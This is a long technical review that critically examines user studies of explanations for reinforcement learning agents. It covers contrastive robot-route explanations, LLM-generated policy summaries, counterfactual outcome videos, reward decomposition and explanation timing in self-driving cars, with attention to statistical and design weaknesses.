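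Every route in the study was good, and the explanations came from the planner's own calculations, so the ratings can't show whether participants' trust was calibrated.

A test of understanding might have favoured the shorter explanation. For example, participants could have been asked whether a different move at grid 8 would have made the trip longer. They could have inferred that it would not, because the shorter explanation states that all other decisions lead to equivalent routes. The complete list gives grid 8 the same prominence as grid 10, where a wrong move adds about four squares to the trip. But the complete list would have the advantage if the question were where the robot goes after grid 7. The study included no questions of either kind, so its results concern only self-rated understanding.

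### The statistics behind the ratings

The researchers compared the seven explanations with an analysis of variance, which tests whether several averages differ by more than would be expected by chance. Its result, a ratio called F, is around 1 if there are no real differences. They report F(6, 2093) = 50.39 for understanding, 211.60 for trust and 2.9967 for time. The 2093 shows that they treated all 2,100 ratings (100 people, three maps and seven explanations) as if each came from a different person.

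This mistake can make differences look either more or less certain than they are. If some participants give high ratings to everything, the analysis counts the variation between people as noise, which makes real differences harder to detect. But if one participant likes a particular type of explanation on all three maps, the analysis counts her opinion three times. In the worst case, each participant's three ratings are identical, so the study effectively has 700 ratings and each F should be about a third of the reported value. Understanding and trust would still differ strongly, with F values of about 17 and 71. The F for time would fall to 1.0, with a p-value of about 0.4 instead of the reported 0.0064, so the evidence that selection saves time is much weaker than the evidence on ratings.

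A large F also doesn't show *which* explanations differ. One of the seven was no explanation, and participants apparently still rated how well they understood it and whether its information was correct. Low scores for that option probably account for much of the large F values. The paper reports no separate test of the whole route against the critical squares, the comparison that matters most for judging selection. The preference figures are the clearest evidence on it.

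The data also contain small signs of careless collection. The participant counts by age add up to 94 instead of 100, and they include three people under 18, although Mechanical Turk requires workers to be adults.

### Did selection save time?

In the example, leaving out three moves shortens the text by only ten words, from 49 to 39, because each remaining sentence gains the word "critical" and a closing sentence covers the other moves. Adding reasons lengthens the text to 75 words. Yet the researchers report that participants spent much less time on this explanation than on the complete list, which they interpret as a lower mental burden.

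Length might explain the time saved if the routes on the 10-by-10 maps had many more uncritical moves than the example does. The researchers don't report how many squares on those maps were critical, or the order in which participants saw the explanations. Order could matter because people usually slow down for the first long text of a new kind. Times for the complete list varied a lot, and the researchers infer that selection especially helps some users. However, a few participants leaving the page open while they did something else would produce the same pattern.

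Even a real reduction in time would not show that the task was easier. The measured time included answering the questions, and someone who gives up on an explanation also finishes quickly. To distinguish efficiency from giving up, the experiment would have needed questions with correct answers.

The argument for selection is stronger for long plans. At seven words a move, describing a route of 1,000 moves takes 7,000 words, or about half an hour of reading. The researchers expect selection to matter more as models grow to millions of states. This is plausible, but their maps were too small to test it.

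### The abstract's claim and the published version

According to the paper's abstract, contrastive explanations can help to increase understanding and trust while reducing cognitive burden. Each claim has some support, but from different explanations. Giving a reason for a single move improved understanding, while describing only critical squares saved time. The explanation that combined the two took less time and gained some trust but did not improve understanding as predicted. The abstract does not mention that describing only critical squares lowered both ratings, or that participants preferred the complete list by more than two to one.

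The researchers released *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations* as a preprint before publishing it in October 2020 at IROS, a robotics conference. Both versions report the same test statistics, percentages and conclusions. The conference version also explains what the rating scales mean, describes the timer and states that all the routes were about equally good. It is slightly more cautious about large models, saying that selection "may" become more important for them, while the preprint called this safe to project.

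In the later conference version, the example that combines critical squares and reasons includes the words "instead of other directions" when explaining why the robot moves south. The preprint's example lacks these words. Since the results are identical, both versions presumably describe the same experiment, but it is unclear which wording participants saw, which makes the experiment harder to interpret. Only the conference wording makes the contrast explicit, though it doesn't name a particular alternative. The added phrases also lengthen the example from 75 to 91 words, which makes it even less likely that brevity alone explains the time saving.

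### Summaries of whole episodes

A complete account doesn't have to be a list. *From Actions to Words* presents SySLLM, a method in which a language model receives a text record of everything the agent did and summarises it:

1. Let the agent complete a number of episodes, or runs of the task. The researchers used 50 in most tasks.
2. Convert each observation and action into words with a separate program, called a captioner. A typical caption describes a locked door ahead with a key to the left, followed by the action "pick up the key".
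3. Give the language model these captions, the rewards, a description of the task and instructions to describe the agent's behaviour. If the record is too long, divide it into parts, summarise each part and then summarise the summaries.
4. Generate several candidate summaries and convert each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
5. Calculate the average of these lists and choose the candidate whose distance from the average is in the middle of the range.

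In the first version of *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) generated ten candidates and chose the fifth closest to the average. They found that the closest candidates tended to be general and the furthest too specific to particular situations.

HIGHLIGHTS shows a few real moments from an agent's behavior, and the viewer has to find a pattern in them. SySLLM states the pattern without showing the moments. For example, its summary of one agent mentions that the agent turns towards the nearest key or door.

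This approach favours common behaviour. If a car misses its exit once in 200 trips, a record of 50 trips has only about a 22% chance of containing the mistake. Even if it does, a language model that looks for recurring patterns may ignore a single case. HIGHLIGHTS selects high-stakes moments however rare they are, and in the user study it searched 300 runs.

A summary can also contain false claims. To check for this, the researchers asked graduate students with experience in reinforcement learning to watch two minutes of each agent and write their own summaries. On average, SySLLM's summaries covered 84% of the experts' points, and the experts' summaries or judgements supported 84% of SySLLM's points, with half credit for partial matches. All the experts rejected SySLLM's claim that one agent frequently checked for walls in its path and in neighbouring squares. The paper concludes that both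 measures were consistently above 80%, but coverage was only 69% for one agent that was also used in the user study. Two minutes of video may also be too short to show a rare mistake, so the experts could have missed the same things as the language model.

### Most people preferred text but did not identify agents better

The user study compared SySLLM with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, the version of HIGHLIGHTS that removes similar clips. The researchers recruited 200 people through Prolific, a website for online studies, and kept 192 after excluding those who failed attention checks or finished implausibly fast. The agents had to find a key and unlock a door on a small grid. One agent could see 7 by 7 squares and succeeded in 93% of its episodes. A short-sighted agent could see only 3 by 3 squares and succeeded in 77%. A third agent moved at random and never succeeded.

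Participants first watched one of the two trained agents for two minutes. They then saw both kinds of summary, rated each on eight scales, and said which better reflected the agent's policy. They rated the text higher on all eight scales, and 75.5% preferred it. The average preference was 5.97 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 was neutral and higher numbers favoured the text.

Participants then received one kind of summary and had to match it to one of three 20-second videos of different agents. They did this three times, once for each agent. With both kinds of summary, they chose correctly more often than the one in three expected from guessing, and the difference between text and highlights was not significant for any agent. One kind could still be moderately better, because with about 96 people in each group, the uncertainty in the difference is roughly 13 percentage points either way.

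In the matching task, people who had watched highlights could look for similar movements in the videos, while readers had to work out from the text what movements to expect. But everyone had already seen both kinds of summary for one of the agents, so the groups were not completely separate. And since one agent acted at random, participants may have identified it because it looked aimless, without understanding much about the others.

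Readers were significantly more confident than viewers when they identified the short-sighted agent (p = 0.0008), but the experiment didn't show that they were more accurate. If they weren't, their extra confidence was unjustified. One participant wrote that an agent seemed to turn random corners and that the summary explained why. But the language model had only the agent's observations, actions and rewards, so any reason it gave was a guess at what would explain the behaviour. A fluent guess may satisfy readers even when it doesn't describe how the agent chooses its actions.

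Unlike the robot study, this study did not compare a few highlights with an explanation of every action. Its highlights were 20 short clips, and its text was also selective. The study suggests that people like being given a finished interpretation, which a set of clips does not provide. The robot study's sentences about critical squares didn't provide one either, which may be partly why participants liked them less than the complete list.

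### Removing repetition without removing content

A summary can be much shorter and still include everything that happened. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) develops such summaries for teams of robots in which each robot follows its own policy and sees only its surroundings. Boggess and Feng also worked on the earlier robot study.

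They draw each episode as a Hasse diagram. Each node is a task, labelled with the robots that did it, and an arrow from one task to another means that the first must come before the second. If task A must precede B and B must precede C, the method deletes the redundant arrow from A to C. They prove that each robot's full sequence of tasks still appears in the diagram. If the order of two tasks is unknown, the diagram has no path between them.

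The baseline was a separate graph for each robot, showing all the task sequences that occurred in 100 episodes. For nine robots and seven tasks in a search-and-rescue mission, these graphs had 534 nodes in total, whereas a Hasse diagram had eight. For four warehouse robots with 19 tasks, the numbers were 1,274 and 20. The comparison exaggerates the saving, because each diagram covers only one episode. In the search-and-rescue task, all 100 episodes produced different diagrams, though many had a similar structure.

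Twenty people used both kinds of summary to answer questions such as which robots were most likely to do a task, or whether one task always had to come before another. On average, they got 4.25 out of 6 right with the compact diagrams and 3.1 with the separate graphs (p ≤ 0.01). Response times were similar.

The ratings hardly changed. Of seven scales, including understanding, satisfaction and trustworthiness, the diagrams scored significantly higher only on completeness (p ≤ 0.04). If the scales were independent and there were no real differences, at least one such result would arise about a quarter of the time. The pattern is still the reverse of that in *From Actions to Words*, where people strongly preferred one kind of summary but did not do measurably better with it. Boggess and colleagues suggest that familiarity with flowcharts may have raised the baseline's ratings.

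The displays differed in more than length. The diagrams came with a table of each robot's tasks, a list of ordering rules and the three most common plans with their probabilities. They also showed which tasks the robots did together, while users of the baseline had to work this out by comparing graphs. The baseline could also mislead users, because it highlighted each robot's most likely sequence separately, and these sequences may not fit into the team's most likely plan. The experiment is therefore evidence for organising information around the questions people will ask, but not for leaving information out.

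A second experiment, with 21 people, tested answers to questions about when robots do a task, why they don't do it and what they do next. Boggess and colleagues' answers included conditions marked as possibly necessary, whereas the baseline listed every condition as certain. In the search-and-rescue task, a typical new answer to a "when" question contained nine certain conditions and two possible ones, compared with 54 certain ones in the baseline. Participants predicted the robots' behaviour significantly better with the new answers for all three types of question, and this time they rated them higher on all seven scales. Including uncertainty did not slow participants down. Here they seem to have readily accepted shorter answers, perhaps because these left out irrelevant conditions and gave them new information.

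### How often a car should explain itself

In studies of automated driving, a "constant" explanation is a display that is always visible or a spoken message at every notable event. The studies don't explain every action literally because that would take too long. A car that makes ten decisions a second makes 9,000 in 15 minutes, and announcing each one in seven words would take about seven hours.

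In *What and When to Explain?*, Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2023) tested mixed-reality graphics added to passengers' view in real vehicles on the road. The graphics showed what the car perceived, what it was paying attention to, or both, and appeared either all the time or only in risky situations. Showing what the car perceived improved passengers' ratings of trust, safety and awareness of the situation without increasing their mental effort. Kim and colleagues conclude that an estimate of traffic risk could control when explanations appear, particularly for passengers who feel overwhelmed.

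*Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024), a review, describes this result more strongly, saying that people preferred explanations in critical and risky traffic to continuous information. It also cites a study by Koo and colleagues in which constant explanations could overload people who still had to do part of the driving. *To Explain or Not to Explain* (2020) showed people driving videos and asked them whether a scene needed an explanation. The review reports that people wanted explanations mainly in near-crashes and emergencies.

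These preferences seem to conflict with those in the robot study, where people wanted to read about every move. The reason may be how much time and attention an explanation takes. Someone reading a web page about a robot's route has nothing else to do and can read a few extra sentences in seconds, but a passenger may be on the phone or watching a film, and a driver has to watch the road. The driving studies are also about explanations during a trip, whereas a policy summary helps someone judge an agent beforehand. A passenger who wants few explanations during a trip might still have wanted a thorough one before buying the car.

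According to the review, Haspiel and colleagues found that drivers preferred to hear an explanation just before the car acted rather than afterwards. A criticality score can identify a state only once the car reaches or predicts it, so a system that explains critical states in advance must forecast them.

The most recent experiment, reported in *When2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026), used a virtual-reality headset to put 41 people in the passenger seat of a simulated self-driving car. Under one policy, a voice explained every event as soon as it began. Under the other, it explained some events at once, some 20 seconds later and some not at all, depending on how important the event was and whether the passenger was watching the road, doing a phone task with regular breaks, or watching a video on the phone. Each participant experienced six combinations of event and activity under both policies.

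Passengers found the selective voice more appropriate and much less disruptive, and their trust did not differ measurably between the two policies. In the robot study, by contrast, leaving out explanations lowered trust. However, that study's participants rated whether an explanation was correct, while the passengers rated their trust in the car's decision about when to speak and, after each set of rides, how reliable and trustworthy they found it.

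The selective voice also left out some messages and delayed others, unlike the constant one, so some of the benefit may have come from waiting for a better moment. Hamid and colleagues set its six responses by hand before recruiting anyone, so the experiment doesn't show that a program could make these choices well. The questionnaires covered appropriateness, interruption, trust and usefulness, but did not test whether passengers could predict the car's behaviour or recognise when it needed help.

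A criticality score alone could not have produced the same choices, because it contains no information about the passenger. When the car brakes for a pedestrian, the state is highly critical whether or not the passenger is watching the road. A passenger who is watching can see the pedestrian, but one who is looking at her phone feels only the sudden braking and may need to be told why.

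## Experiments on showing users the alternative outcome

A program can simulate an alternative and show the result instead of describing it in a sentence. Since 2022, several experiments have tested whether people who see an alternative understand an agent better than people who see only what the agent did. Some displays show a different action and its consequences, while others show a different situation in which the agent would have acted as the user wanted.

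### Two courses of action in one video

Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, present a method called COViz. It adapts their group's earlier method for comparing two agents so that it compares two actions of the same agent. In their highway simulation it works as follows:

1. Let the car drive. In every state, save the situation and make the car take the action with the second-highest value.
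2. Let the car follow its own policy again and record the next seven states.
3. Return to the saved situation and continue with the action the car prefers.
4. After 200 simulations, rank the states by importance and show the top four.

The viewer sees the real car in green and a red rectangle that starts from the same place and follows the alternative course.

The importance of a state is the difference in value between the places where the two courses end, as in the comparison of two agents, but here only one car's values are used. This formula leaves out rewards along the way, so a state scores zero if one course loses the car several points but both end in the same lane.

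Amitai and colleagues also tried selecting states by the gap between action values, as HIGHLIGHTS does, but found this unsuitable for showing a contrast in their driving simulation. In the states with the largest gaps, the car had a strong incentive to return to its original path after one deviation, so the two courses looked almost identical. They note that this depends on the task, since some deviations are irreversible.

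The second-best action isn't always the alternative the user has in mind, either. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises COViz for choosing the alternative by a rule of thumb and for handling only discrete actions, such as "faster" or "turn left". If a car can choose among 200 steering angles, the second-best may be almost the same as the best.

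### Splitting an action value by type of reward

Amitai and colleagues compared their videos with reward decomposition, which shows what kinds of reward the agent expects. The agent learns a separate action value for each type of reward *c* and chooses the action with the highest total:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{c} Q_c(s,a)$$

Suppose the car's rewards cover driving time and the risk of a crash. Leaving the motorway is worth −10 for time and −2 for risk, and staying on is worth −25 and −1. The totals are −12 and −26, so the car leaves. A bar chart of the four numbers shows that the car leaves to save time, even though the expected risk is slightly higher.

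The agent uses these numbers to decide what to do, so saying that it left to save time is justified. However, the designer has to build the agent this way from the start and divide its rewards into types that users understand.

### What the outcome videos added

In Amitai and colleagues' experiments, participants judged the learned preferences of three simulated cars. Each car earned different rewards for driving fast, changing lanes and keeping to the right-hand lane. One car earned 8 points for speed, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for the right-hand lane. For each pair of reward types, participants said which one the car preferred.

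In the first experiment, 115 people each saw one kind of explanation for all three cars. In the second, 49 people saw a different kind for each car.

| What participants saw | Correct answers, first experiment | Correct answers, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| A summary of the car's behaviour | 31% | not tested |
| Chosen and alternative courses | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| Both courses and reward bars | 64% | 63% |

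Combining the outcome videos with the reward bars did significantly better than either explanation alone in both experiments (p < 0.001). The videos alone and the bars alone did not differ significantly in either experiment.

The advantage of the outcome videos over a plain summary is less certain. The paper reports a significant improvement over the summary (p = 0.002), apparently for the combination. But with 27 people each in the combination and summary groups, the printed test statistic would give a p-value below 0.0001, so the result may be for one of the separate explanations instead. The paper therefore doesn't clearly report a test of the 11-point gap between the outcome videos and the summary.

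People who saw only one explanation also had low accuracy in absolute terms. *Explaining Agent Preferences & Behavior* (Septon, Amitai and Amir, 2023) calls their accuracy better than random, which is true only if guessing is right one time in three. The paper mentions a third possible answer, that the car is indifferent, but all three cars had different rewards for the three behaviours, so that answer should never have been correct. Someone who tossed a coin between the other two answers would have been right half the time, more often than people who saw only the outcome videos or only the bars.

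*Explaining Agent Preferences & Behavior*, a short paper, proposes "contrastive highlights", which use the same second-best action and importance formula as COViz. It reports two experiments, with 90 and 50 people, and the same advantage for the combination. Apart from the summary group, the designs and numbers match those of the COViz experiments so closely that these are probably the same studies and shouldn't count as separate confirmation.

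The combination did so much better because the videos and the bars give different information. The videos show where each action leads but not which consequence the agent values. If the green car moves into the right-hand lane and the red one stays in the middle, the agent may value the lane or the act of changing lanes. The bars can show which, and the video shows what their numbers mean on the road. Amitai and colleagues cite a similar result by Anderson and colleagues (2019), who found that only people given both reward bars and saliency maps understood an agent in a strategy game significantly better than a control group.

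However, the paper's description suggests that the bars also differed between displays, covering only the chosen action when shown alone but both actions when shown with the videos. Some of the improvement may therefore come from comparing two sets of bars rather than from watching the alternative outcome. Including a group that saw both sets of bars but no alternative video would have made it possible to measure the effect of the extra bars.

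### Separating highlights from reward bars

In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) tested the choice of states and the reward bars separately. Half of the participants saw states chosen by HIGHLIGHTS, and the other half saw states drawn at random from the agent's runs. Some people in each half also saw reward bars. Participants again had to work out which rewards an agent prioritised.

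The researchers ran the experiment with 127 people and four highway cars, and again with 159 people and three Pac-Man agents. Participants saw eight states for each car and five for each Pac-Man agent.

| Comparison | Highway | Pac-Man |
|---|---|---|
| Highlights against random states, without bars | No significant difference | Highlights better (p = 0.002) |
| Highlights against random states, with bars | No significant difference | No significant difference |
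| Bars against no bars, with highlights | Bars better (p = 0.018) | Bars better (p < 0.001) |
| Bars against no bars, with random states | Bars better (p = 0.014) | Bars better (p < 0.001) |

The reward bars helped in every comparison, whereas highlights had a significant overall effect only in Pac-Man and only without bars. If people can read an agent's priorities from a chart, it matters less which moment the chart comes from. Septon and colleagues suggest that the highway car may also have behaved in too few distinct ways for highlights to reveal much.

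They point to some difficult cases in which highlights seemed to help even when people also saw bars. For the car that earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, 55% of people with highlights and bars recognised that speed mattered more, compared with 44% of those with random states and bars. Without bars, 26% recognised this with highlights and 18% with random states. The uncertainty ranges of the two groups with bars overlap widely, so this is only weak evidence that highlights helped them.

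The effect of the bars is also hard to separate from the effect of the format. People without bars watched short videos, while people with bars saw still pictures, because the bars change from state to state and take time to read. The comparison between highlights and random states doesn't have this problem, since both groups saw the same format.

The Pac-Man test also favoured the bars because participants could read part of the correct answer from the action values in them. The researchers had determined each agent's preferences from its action values and its behaviour over several games. The rewards alone did not give the correct answers, because normal pills are so common that an agent may pursue them even if each one earns little.

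In the highway version, the chart showed bars for all five actions, so people could compare the car's choice with its alternatives. In the Pac-Man version, it showed bars only for the chosen action, because several joystick commands do the same thing. The bars clearly helped there too, so at least some of their benefit doesn't depend on seeing an alternative.

### Changing the situation instead of the action

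If Pac-Man takes a detour to a power pill, an outcome video can show what would happen on the direct route. *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) instead shows a slightly altered picture in which the agent would take the direct route. If a ghost is missing from the altered picture, the viewer can infer that the agent was avoiding that ghost.

They treat this as image translation, like turning a picture of a horse into one of a zebra. States in which the agent goes left form one category, states in which it goes right form another, and a neural network learns to convert states from one category to the other. The network is trained to produce realistic pictures that belong to the new category. It is also trained to recover the original picture from the converted one, which discourages unnecessary changes.

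All 81 participants saw five states that HIGHLIGHTS-DIV chose for each of three Pac-Man agents. One group saw only these states, one also saw altered pictures from an older method, and one also saw altered pictures from the new method. Participants then selected the objects that mattered most to each agent's strategy. The average scores out of 3 were 0.8 without altered pictures, 1.18 with the older method and 1.65 with the new one. The new method's advantage over no altered pictures was significant (p = 0.001).

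This understanding did not help people choose an agent for a particular purpose. The groups did not differ significantly in how well they judged which of two agents would score more points or survive longer. Huber and colleagues point out that these judgments also require knowledge of the game. An aggressive agent can score a lot by eating blue ghosts, but people often assume that an agent that survives longer will score more.

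The gain in understanding is surprising because many of the pictures were probably wrong. In computational tests, the three Pac-Man agents chose the intended action for only 46% to 59% of the new method's pictures and 20% to 28% of the older method's. The error rate in the user study may have been different because that study used a narrower set of target actions. Participants may have learned from seeing which objects changed, even when the change would not have altered the agent's action.

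The researchers also filtered the groups unequally. They excluded people who had not looked at any of the altered pictures, a rule that could not apply to the group without those pictures. Nobody was excluded from that group, compared with seven of the 30 people in the new method's group, so some of the difference may reflect how attentive the remaining people were.

### The state the agent expected

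Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, also show a different situation, but start from the action the user wanted. A world model is a network that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. They add a reverse world model, which predicts the earlier state from the later one:

$$\Pr(s_t \mid s_{t+1}, a_t)$$

Suppose the car drives past its exit because a lorry hides the sign. The ordinary model predicts what the road would look like if the car had left the motorway. The reverse model works back from that prediction to a likely starting point, such as the same road without the lorry. The user can then see what may have prevented the car from leaving. However, the procedure does not check that the agent would choose the desired action in the generated state.

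Seventy people watched agents try to make coffee in a simple game world with invented recipes. The agents had trained in a fixed environment, and the researchers then moved, removed or blocked an object. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots, and for 37 participants each snapshot came with a generated picture of what the agent had expected. Participants then chose which of four objects had caused the problem and which of four descriptions matched what had happened to it, so a random answer had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

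| Change to the environment | Correct with the expected state | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-essential object removed | 27% | 3% |
| Essential object moved | 86% | 33% |
| Essential object blocked | 62% | 27% |
| Essential object removed | 84% | 42% |
| All four | 65% | 27% |

Each of these differences is significant. People who saw the expected states also reported more satisfaction (p = 0.004), more trust (p = 0.034) and less mental effort (p < 0.001). They took about as long per scenario as the other group (3.6 minutes compared with 3.7).

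The accuracy gain is large, but the task resembled a spot-the-difference puzzle. The agents were trained on only one arrangement of objects, so a picture of what they expected could reveal which object was missing or misplaced. A photograph of the original room might have helped just as much, but no group received one. Singh and colleagues also deliberately trained agents that would fail after small changes, and an agent with more varied training might not have such a definite expectation.

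The higher trust isn't necessarily better calibrated. Participants had watched the agents fail or work inefficiently in all four scenarios, and the experiment didn't test whether they trusted a reliable agent more than an unreliable one. One question was whether they were wary of "the tool", so some may have been rating the error report instead of the agent. The experiment also didn't test whether participants could help the agent succeed by changing its surroundings, which is the practical benefit the researchers hope for.

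### Better answers without better ratings

Singh and colleagues found improvements in both test results and ratings. In most of the other studies, the explanation that improved people's answers did not make them feel better informed.

In the first COViz experiment, participants gave the fewest correct answers with the plain summary and the most with the combination, but their satisfaction did not differ significantly, averaging 5.4 out of 7 for the plain summary and 5.29 for the combination. In the second experiment, where participants could compare the explanations, 57% ranked the outcome videos first and 53% ranked the combination last. They always saw the combination last, so fatigue may have contributed to its low ranking. Some participants said it was confusing, and Amitai and colleagues suggest letting users reveal the information gradually.

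Reward bars also improved people's answers in both of Septon and colleagues' experiments, without a corresponding rise in confidence or satisfaction. With the altered pictures of Pac-Man, satisfaction may have fallen. It was significantly lower with the older method's pictures than with no pictures. For the new method, the researchers tested only whether satisfaction was higher than without pictures and got p = 0.996. A test in the opposite direction would have given about 0.004. Some participants complained about visual errors in the pictures, and the extra effort of interpreting the pictures may also have reduced satisfaction.

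*ACTER* searches for changes to a recorded run that would have avoided a failure. Participants preferred its explanations to simpler ones but did not become better at diagnosing or correcting failures.

### The choice of state and the choice of contrast

An experiment would need four groups to separate the benefit of seeing a critical state from the benefit of seeing an alternative outcome. The groups would see either critical or ordinary states, with or without the alternative outcome. None of these studies compares all four. Septon and colleagues' design has this structure, but it uses bars that show expected rewards instead of outcomes.

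Several studies keep the states fixed and vary what they show users at each one. In the COViz experiments, everyone saw the same four states of a given car, so the rise from 31% to 42% in the first experiment is the most direct estimate of how much showing the alternative course helps. *GANterfactual-RL* makes a similar comparison for altered situations and reports a larger gain.

In *Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Gajcin, Jeromela and Dusparic (2024) also showed HIGHLIGHTS states to all participants. Their explanations describe changes that would *not* have altered the agent's action, as in "even if the lorry had been further away, the car would still have braked". Each of the 90 participants saw one of three versions of the explanations and then predicted the agent's actions in new states. The three groups were right 69%, 75% and 78% of the time, and the differences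 were not significant. These scores are high for a choice among six actions, but every group received explanations, so people might have done as well after seeing the states alone. The accuracy figures in the other studies should be compared with a control group for the same reason.

In their study of policy updates, Solomon and colleagues instead kept the display fixed and varied the grid. When an update had made the agent worse, people who saw the grid with the largest difference made correct decisions 73% of the time, compared with 42% for those who saw the grid they had already corrected. The two groups were almost equally satisfied, at 4.90 and 4.98 out of 7. A contrast can therefore be much more useful in one situation than in another, though this study compared two policies rather than two actions of one policy.

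Amitai and colleagues found signs of the same effect when they repeated their main experiment with states drawn at random from the cars' drives. In informative states, the outcome videos, the reward bars and the combination of the two all helped, with no significant difference between them. In less informative states, only people who saw the combination did better than chance.
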